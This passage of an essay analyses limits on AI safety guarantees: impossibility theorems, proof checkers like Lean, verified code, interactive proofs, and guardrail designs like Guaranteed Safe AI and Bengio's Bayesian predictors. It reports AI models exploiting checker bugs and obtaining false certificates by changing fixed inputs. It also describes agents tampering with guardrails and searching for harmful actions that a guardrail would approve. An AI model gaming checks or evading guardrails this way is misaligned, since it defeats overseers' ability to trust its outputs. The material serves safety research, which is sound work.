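The problem remains under a slightly weaker definition. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities, which must be within 0.25 of the truth for every program. Some program provably stops with probability of at least 0.99, but the system must always abstain on it. However, this standard still applies to each program separately. Most guarantees in this field limit the error rate over a distribution of cases, and a system could get G wrong without exceeding such a limit. If "human-level" also meant matching people on nearly all problems rather than all, one contrived program wouldn't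 be enough to show a conflict.

### Certainty against scope

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes a formula that would cover all AI systems. Certainty is 1 minus the highest error probability on any input:

C = 1 − max over inputs of Pr[wrong answer]

Scope is the complexity of the sets of possible inputs and outputs:

S = K(inputs) + K(outputs)

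K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the set. Floridi conjectures that a single constant k, between 0 and 1, satisfies

C × S ≤ k

for every "sufficiently expressive" system. A perfectly reliable system would then have to be narrow, and a broad one would have to make some errors.

According to Floridi, a derivation from information theory or complexity theory could prove the conjecture, and a system that was both broad and almost perfectly reliable would refute it. If forced to choose, he would expect it to survive as an "empirical regularity" without a proof.

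*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) refuted the formula within months, using both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In one version, no valid program is the beginning of another, so every program has at least 1 bit. S is then at least 2, and any system that never errs has C × S of at least 2, which is more than k. This includes the pocket calculator that Floridi uses as an example of certainty. For the other version, Immediato constructs a system that is always correct and whose outputs take as long to describe as you like. C stays at 1 while S grows without limit, so the conjecture would be false even with a larger constant.

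A defender of the conjecture could say that such systems aren't "sufficiently expressive", a term that Floridi doesn't define formally. Immediato answers that ruling them out on that basis would also rule out the finite symbolic systems that motivated the conjecture.

The two measures also fit the idea poorly. "All texts of up to a million characters" takes one line of code to describe, while a list of 1,000 random ten-digit numbers takes about 25,000 bits, so a program that looks up those numbers is measured as having a wider scope than a chatbot. For a system without randomness, certainty is 1 if the system never errs and 0 if it errs on even one input, so a gradual trade-off is impossible.

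In an earlier reply, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025) objected that engineers couldn't apply the formula because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It also argued that a system's reliability depends on the people and setting around it. Floridi himself agrees with Alberto Messina's suggestion that Shannon's measure of information would be more practical.

The intuition may still be right. To test it, someone would have to choose a computable measure of breadth, an error rate and a class of systems in advance, then check whether broader systems always have weaker proved limits. One clear exception would refute it. The most likely candidate is a proof checker, which can be small and reliable yet accept proofs from any branch of mathematics.

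### Advice that an attacker can also read

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it described such behaviour to a user who claimed to be the coworker and wanted to be prepared. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* to ask whether a cleverer answer could help the honest user without helping the dishonest one.

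The setting is a game between an attacker and a defender in which one gains whatever the other loses. Both players get advice from an AI that knows more than they do or computes better. The AI lacks situational awareness, meaning it can't tell who is asking, so it gives both the same advice.

In their simplest game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1. If both or neither choose the right place, each gets 1/2.

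| Who knows where the treasure is | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When only the defender knows, the attacker still guesses correctly half the time and then takes a half share, so the defender averages (1/2 + 1)/2, or 3/4. Public advice eliminates the whole gain because the attacker can use it equally well.

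The main theorem concerns games that are too large for the players to solve. According to the theorem, three conditions can't all hold: the AI gives the defender enough help to find the best strategy in every game, the attacker still can't find theirs in at least one game, and the advice is public.

The proof depends on how easily an attacker can work out one strategy from the other. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, and an intruder who gets through does damage of 1 on the left or 2 on the right. The guard does best to watch the right door two thirds of the time, which makes the expected damage 2/3 at either door. The intruder's best plan makes the guard's two options equally good, and one equation shows that this means attacking the right door a third of the time. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which of them the best plans use. Advice that solves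 this for the defender solves it for the attacker too, who only has to solve a set of linear equations. (If attackers could already solve such games unaided, the conflict would exist even without advice. Most researchers believe that some games are too hard for players limited in this way, but nobody has proved it.)

The theorem sets the strongest form of helpfulness against a very weak form of harmlessness. It doesn't show how much harm an AI could prevent by being slightly less helpful. It also assumes pure conflict, but many requests, such as a student's question about algebra, involve no attacker.

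Even in pure conflict, an AI can sometimes help the defender by choosing what to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, each side wins the two it controls, and the defender averages 1/2, the same as without advice. If the AI reveals only the situations that the defender controls, the defender wins both of those and half of the others, for an average of 3/4. Similarly, a software company can tell everyone to install an update without explaining the flaw it fixes, although a skilled attacker may work that out from the update.

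Selective disclosure can also backfire when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. In another of the paper's games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that wants to help the defender will announce when the defender is strong, since this deters the attack and raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that the defender is weak and make a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. The AI would do better if it could commit in advance to saying nothing.

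Developers can weaken the assumption that advice is public by vetting users, asking follow-up questions or encrypting an answer so that only the defender can read it. An attacker may still pose as a defender if the advice is valuable enough.

### Which of these conflicts come from capability?

| Work | What safety means | What holds up | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | No harmful output for any input | Worst-case hardness for tolerances below 2^(−m) | Expressiveness, one part of capability |
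| Panigrahy and Sharan | No false claims | The theorem, under its definitions | The definitions of safety and human-level reasoning |
| Floridi | A correct answer to every input | The intuition, but not the formula | Breadth, if a corrected version is true |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Some game in which the attacker can't find the best strategy | The theorem, for public advice in pure conflict | Ignorance of the user's purpose |

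A useful test is whether a theorem also applies to weak systems. Yao's hardness result applies to any ordinary logic circuit with enough inputs. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs, so the result does concern one aspect of capability, but only for a verifier that must handle every possible design. Panigrahy and Sharan's result applies even to a program that always answers "don't know". Every accurate system has a program it can't approve, so greater capability doesn't create the problem.

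The conflict between helping defenders and helping attackers does depend on capability, because public advice only matters if the AI can provide something the attacker couldn't find or work out alone. An AI that provides no more than a search engine gives attackers little new information, while one that can find new software flaws helps them a great deal. A more capable AI may also be better at judging who is asking, but attackers can use capable AI to write a more convincing cover story.

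## Do guarantees about checked outputs survive a more capable system?

A developer can let an AI system produce anything and use only the outputs that pass a check, instead of limiting how the system behaves. The check compares each output with a specification, a formal statement of the requirements the output must meet. If the check is sound, meaning that it never passes an output that violates the specification, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the system works or what data it was trained on.

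### Why a stronger prover doesn't weaken a proof checker

The best examples come from mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author states a theorem and writes a proof of it. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from fixed logical rules. Lean's other tools help the author find a proof, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

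It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If the rules are consistent and the kernel applies them correctly, no false statement has a proof that the kernel would accept, so even the most capable prover can't find one. Soundness covers every possible proof, so a stronger prover can only prove more true statements. By contrast, guarantees based on imitation or calibration hold only for a certain distribution of cases, and a more capable system can leave that distribution.

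In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The conjecture implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that both proofs come with Lean versions. Anthropic's has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the fewest operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables is about n^2.25. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI formalized the exponent in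 Lean.

The Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, from the same month, has 17.4 million lines. Reading it nonstop at ten seconds a line would take five and a half years. AI results with Lean certificates have a short but encouraging record. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* on 20 November that nobody had yet needed to retract one, while several AI results without a certificate had failed.

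### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even and triple it and add 1 when it's odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda, an independent checker, did make that check, but a week-old version had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

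OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find another soundness bug that July, according to release notes from Lean (2026), and an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity then found several more. Lean's developers fixed all of them.

A prover's capability matters when the checker is unsound. A kernel with a bug accepts some false statements, and it protects people only while nobody finds them. Similarly, an image classifier can pass every random test and still have adversarial examples. A stronger prover is better at finding the false statements a kernel will accept, especially if its training rewards it for getting proofs accepted.

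Running several checkers helps if they don't share an exploitable bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) doubted the value of extra checkers because he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past the main kernel. He prefers a smaller kernel with fewer built-in features, like those of some other proof assistants. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs OpenAI's cybersecurity model found. This partly addresses Paulson's doubt, although these errors came from a deliberate search rather than from someone's false theorem. The two remedies are compatible, and a smaller kernel is also easier to verify.

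By October, after AI models had helped to break Lean's checker, Lean came with four extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that whatever this kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so relying on the proof still requires some trust in the official kernel. The developers also made a version in another programming language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

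### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel certifies only the statement written in the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

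That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the even number, his version required their sum minus the even number to be zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0, and the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed six kernel checks, but 3 + 3 was the right answer only for 6 among the 999,998 even numbers he tested.

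A person can usually check that a short formal statement has its intended meaning, which is far easier than following the proof. But some statements are long. When the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement took about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

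Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their comparison matters to anyone relying on the written proof, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough by any route. The general result covers every possible text, and a mathematician can still check a particular statement.

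### AI-written programs with proofs

The same method works for software. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets this specification for every input, including inputs that tests would have missed.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 38% of 4,006 such tasks in Lean, and nine models together solved 41.8%. Success rates depend heavily on the language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the benchmark's overall rates for Lean and for Dafny and Verus, which find more of the proof automatically, as well as the result of OpenAI's o3 on VERINA, a smaller test. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents on CLEVER, where the AI also has to write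 the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to whole software repositories.

| Year | Test | Tasks fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Dafny | 82% |
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Verus | 44% |
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Lean | 27% |
| 2025 | VERINA, 189 tasks in Lean | 4.9% |
| 2025 | CLEVER, 161 tasks in Lean | 0.6% |
| 2026 | CLEVER, best agent | 36.6% |
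| 2026 | Vero, 43 repositories in Lean | 62.8% |

The 2026 result on CLEVER understates the agents' ability. The agents reported errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators agreed with every report. On tasks without such errors, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. In ten of Vero's repositories, every agent failed, mostly because the specifications covered several modules at once.

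A verifier can also accept most programs while proving very little about them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on the result for Dafny to prove. The prompt supplied examples of correct behaviour, which Dafny assumed instead of proving. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. The share of meaningful proofs may be a little higher, since a condition can be meaningful without referring to such a specification.

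In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every proof must refer to such a specification. Even so, 11.5% of verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A weak specification can explain such failures. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that always returns 0 meets the specification.

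The best evidence for the method comes from lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems guarantees that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack the code with more than 105 million test runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash lean-zip through an unverified part. A 156-byte file could trigger either problem.

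### Questions that a liar can't answer

A written proof is not the only way to convince a checker. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest verifier puts random questions to a powerful prover that may lie. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a simple example in 1986. The prover wants to show that two networks of points and lines are really different, and not the same network with the points renamed. One round goes as follows:

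1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. It renames the points of that network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which network it came from.

If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can compare the renamed network with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are the same, random renaming produces each possible result equally often whichever network the verifier chose, so the prover has no information about the choice and is right half the time. The probability that a false claim passes every round is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, for 20 rounds and about one in a trillion for 40.

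This bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, for the same reason that no detector can distinguish perfect imitations from human text. But it assumes that the coin stays secret. An AI system that could read the verifier's memory or predict its random numbers would pass every round.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include deciding whether a logical formula is true for all settings of its variables, which Yao's argument that verifying safety is intractable relies on. A verifier that can't solve such a problem alone could therefore learn the answer from a stronger system without trusting it. The stronger system might still need exponential time, and somebody would first have to express "safe" as a formula.

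Researchers have begun to train models as provers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. No model could prove a wrong answer this way, though the trained model failed to prove some of its correct answers.

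In a 2024 study on school mathematics, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained the verifier as well as the provers. Some provers produced wrong solutions meant to look right, and the verifier learned to detect them. The honest provers' solutions became easier for people to check. But no soundness theorem guarantees that a learned verifier will reject wrong solutions, so a stronger prover may find some that it accepts.

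### Guarantees that depend on hard problems

Cryptography offers proofs that are much shorter and easier to check. Some let a computer confirm the result of a huge calculation in a fraction of a second. Most of these proofs are only computationally sound, which means false proofs that would pass the check exist but would take too long to find. Digital signatures have the same weakness.

Suppose the fastest known way to forge a proof takes 2¹²⁸ operations. A million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 11 billion years. If an AI system discovered a method that took 2⁶⁴ operations, the same chips would finish in about a fiftieth of a second. Extra hardware hardly threatens such a guarantee, but a faster method could break it, and AI systems have become good at finding new ideas in mathematics.

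Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) still described cryptographic codes as unbreakable. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Aaronson says this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The refutation alone doesn't break a cipher, because ciphers rely on other problems, and a method that beats exponential growth can still be far too slow at the sizes in use. But it shows that AI can overturn a hardness assumption that researchers had relied on.

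AI can also prove that problems are hard, as it did with VP ≠ VNP, after which Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose to 96%. But even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't make encryption unconditionally safe, because it would only show that some cases of certain problems are hard. A cipher is safe only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

### Certifying a physical design

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Nakul Vyas and Iliya Stoev, 2026) applies a separate checker to engineering and science. A language model proposes a design, such as an electrical filter or a strand of DNA that stays stable at a given temperature. Ordinary code then calculates from published equations whether the design meets the goal. If it doesn't, the code reports which limit the design broke and by how much, and the model tries again. The result is "certified", "impossible"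 or "unknown".

Vyas and Stoev found that a model can obtain a certificate for a false claim even when the engine that checks it is correct. In one test, they asked the model to verify that two black holes with fixed masses of 36 and 29 suns had a chirp mass, a quantity that governs their gravitational waves, of 50 suns. The true value is 28.1 suns. When the model could enter the masses itself, in 10 of 15 trials it entered a different pair that did give 50 and received a certificate. Vyas and Stoev's structural contract takes the fixed quantities directly from the goal, lets the model choose only the free ones, and has the engine calculate the rest.

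| Proposer | Feasible designs certified | False certificates, model can change fixed values | False certificates, structural contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 of 50 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 50 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | 0 of 25 | Not tested |

Without the engine, Gemini produced valid designs for 26 of the 50 feasible goals. The contract also prevented false certificates in 30 further trials, including 15 with a deliberate fault in the engine. By the rule of three, 80 trials without a false certificate are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%. However, the guarantee comes from the design of the interface, and the trials only check that the code implements that design.

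The guarantee carried over from Gemini to Llama 3.3 because neither model could write the value that the engine certified. The weaker Llama model provides much less evidence that the guarantee carries over. It reached no verdict in any trial, so it had no chance to obtain a false certificate, and Vyas and Stoev ran it only with the forgeable checker. All three are well behind the strongest models of 2026, which might look for bugs in the engine itself.

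Only the "certified" verdict is supported by a calculation. The system declares a goal impossible after several different attempts fail for the same reason, and it wrongly declared one feasible drug formulation impossible. A certificate shows only that a design satisfies the equations, so a certified drug particle could still clump together in a laboratory because of forces the equations omit.

### Which harms can a specification cover?

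Nobody seems to have measured what share of feared harms can be specified. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. One example in the paper of what it might prevent is unauthorized exfiltration, such as an AI system copying secret data to an outside computer.

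That example can be partly specified. A developer could require a proof that an AI-written program never contacts an address outside an approved list. The program could still hide a secret in a message to an approved address, and a rule against that would have to define what counts as a secret and every way of encoding one.

Specifications work best for precisely defined events inside a computer, such as memory errors, forbidden file access or a payment to the wrong account. Preventing these events is important because attackers often depend on them. Manipulation, harmful advice and help with building weapons depend on what words mean and what people do with them, and no one has a formal definition that separates them from legitimate persuasion, medicine or chemistry. Most of the harms people fear from very capable AI probably also lack such a definition, or involve physical effects that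 a proof can cover only through a model of the world.

A gap in a specification also becomes more dangerous as the system improves. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. In their tests this was a sensible shortcut, but a system with bad aims could use the same freedom to add behaviour that the specification doesn't mention. A file containing a valid proof may also do something unrelated to the proof when a computer processes it. Xena describes isolating Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the machine before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file.

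## Can an AI system be designed so that its guarantee holds as it gets stronger?

A proof checker's guarantee still holds when the prover gets stronger, but it covers only outputs that someone can specify completely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to an AI system's effects on the outside world. In the proposed framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

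The AI can remain an untrusted black box. It proposes a plan with a safety certificate, and a gatekeeper allows the plan only if the certificate is valid. The certificate may be a full proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing power grows.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that testing could provide this much confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compared AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers later used a better theory of structures to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

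### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the framework object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of rules that a prover could use. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

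A prover would also need detailed data about the starting conditions. Critics argue that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The critics conclude that strong proofs against the most serious AI threats are out of reach for now.

Defenders reply that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is sound. For example, engineers can safely rely on a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, if that prediction is true. To show that a virus can't infect people, defenders suggest checking each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approving the virus only if no pair could let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

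Other examples are narrower still. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence not on a safety board's approved list, so a proof would have to cover only the synthesizer. An AI could be allowed to control a power grid only while a simple backup controller could still rescue the grid a moment later.

These examples show that some useful proofs don't require a complete simulation, but each proof covers something narrower than harmlessness. A sequence that codes for a toxin could hurt people without any virus entering a cell, and a list of approved sequences only restricts machines that enforce it.

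One critic, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, thought that monitoring a system in use, which defenders recommend, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, since a monitor can detect that a proof's assumptions have failed. The critic also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the framework is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. This complaint is harder to answer, because defenders accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and none of their examples shows how to build a sound model of human psychology, which a proof against manipulation would need.

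Greater capability makes the framework's proofs easier to find, but it also gives the AI more ways to find a plan that is safe in the model and harmful in reality.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started the Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme has a £59 million budget and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

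Rapid progress in AI changed both parts of this plan. In November 2025, ARIA stopped an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine-learning capabilities and moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It expected ordinary models to acquire many of those capabilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected.

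ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. Ammann now puts cybersecurity first.

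ARIA has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. This groundwork falls well short of the original goal of a powerful AI system working in the physical world with a proven limit on the harm it can do.

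The new direction is partly a concession to the critics' point. In cybersecurity, much of what a prover has to model is code, which does have complete rules. An earlier American programme showed that this can work, when verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce the work such proofs take, but notes that trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

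### Letting the system learn its world model

If nobody can write a good enough world model, an AI system might learn one and track its own uncertainty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail of this kind. The system gives each of many theories of the world a prior weight, then adjusts the weights according to how well each theory predicts the data. The adjusted weights are called the posterior.

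Before an action, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Suppose 100 theories have equal weight, and 99 predict no harm from an action while one predicts a 50% chance of harm. The average prediction is 0.5%, but the system's cautious estimate is 50%.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, from some point on, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided that the data are independent draws from one source and the true theory started with some weight. The theorem doesn't show when that point comes.

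The paper also covers data that are not independent draws, such as an agent's experience. As with the help-seeking imitator, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. The system can therefore keep every theory whose weight is above that level and use the highest estimate of harm among them.

This caution can severely limit what the system does. If the true theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, any theory with a weight of at least 1 in 20,000 can block an action. If the true theory started at 2^(−1,000), which is plausible when the theories include every computer program, even extremely far-fetched theories can block actions, and the system may refuse almost everything.

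More data helps by eliminating wrong theories. New kinds of tasks make the guardrail stricter, because theories that agree about familiar situations can disagree about unfamiliar ones. The 2024 paper also describes how an agent might tamper with its guardrail by steering towards situations where harm occurs but the system doesn't record it. A more capable agent would probably be better at such tampering.

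### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

The 2024 bound assumes exact Bayesian reasoning, which a real neural network can only approximate. A network might also develop goals and skew its answers to serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for a system that estimates the probability of one statement given another.

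The predictor is trained to match the posterior determined by a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. Its training loss is zero only if it gives the posterior's answer to every query. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, although those answers can still be wrong.

Training on ordinary text could teach the predictor to imitate people, including their goals, so a separate program relabels the data before training. Measurements and proved theorems count as facts, but most text becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said. The predictor must explain why the society said it and consider the truth of the claim as one possible cause. When someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the predictor should then estimate whether the statement is true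 rather than predict what a person would say.

The second precaution is that developers never reward or select a predictor during training for what happens after it gives its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes, as well as saving several versions of the predictor and keeping the one that had the best effects in use. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but developers can use observations of those consequences only as data for a later model.

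The paper expresses this neutrality as a symmetry. Suppose a point starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences its direction. A forecaster could use this influence to bring the point to +5. Under the symmetry, the forecaster's push at any position must mirror its push at the opposite position. A forecaster aiming for +5 breaks this rule because it pushes right at both +3 and −3. The symmetry doesn't exclude every goal, since a forecaster aiming for 0 would push left at +3 and right at −3, which the rule allows. An imperfect predictor will almost always make some asymmetric errors, so the paper requires the symmetry only of the training process.

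This neutrality may be hard to maintain over many generations of models, because a company that keeps the designs its customers like and drops the others is selecting for consequences, even if no single training run does.

The design is also far from today's systems. Developers would have to train the predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. The paper states what the relabelling program must do but doesn't provide the program, and it reports no experiments.

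### Harm estimates as a guardrail

Ordinary code decides whether to release each answer. The designers choose a harm, and the code obtains two estimates of its probability from the predictor, one for releasing the answer and one for withholding it. It then compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

increase = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

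If the increase reaches a threshold α, the code withholds the answer. The same check could screen actions proposed by an untrusted agent, but the paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a second limit, A, over the whole period of use, relative to a reference distribution in which the system never answers. For a rare harm, limiting the increase to A is almost the same as capping the density ratio at e^A, the kind of limit that protects best against rare disasters. If A is 0.69, the harm can become at most about twice as likely.

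The paper's simpler safety result applies as computing power grows without limit. The predictor's answers approach those of the honest posterior, so its guardrail approaches the one the posterior would provide. If that ideal guardrail keeps the total increase within A, so does the trained system in the limit. More computation strengthens the guarantee because safety here follows from the predictor's accuracy.

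No real system reaches the limit, however, and at any finite stage the convergence still allows the predictor to be badly wrong on a small share of queries. Those errors may be acceptable if people ask typical questions. But an agent that searches for a harmful action the guardrail will approve is searching for exactly those errors, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples.

A predictor might also pass through a dangerous stage on its way to the limit. The main theorem, numbered 5.26, therefore covers every step of training:

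chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C group all the predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands of similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. In each band, the share after training is therefore at most C × R. The overall share is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R.

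If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

### Would an honest posterior be cautious enough?

Both results require the honest posterior to be an adequate guardrail. The limit result assumes this directly. If the posterior were not adequate, it would count as dangerous, and successful training would lead towards danger.

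Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure adequacy, because small increases can build up. Suppose α is 0.01 and the increases simply add:

| Answers released | Odds of harm multiplied by up to | Limit for a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing the total budget A among the answers. To keep the odds of a harm from more than doubling over a billion answers, each answer would have to add less than a billionth to the log-odds. No network is likely to estimate harm that precisely. This condition gets harder to meet as a system becomes more capable, because people give a more useful system more questions and longer tasks.

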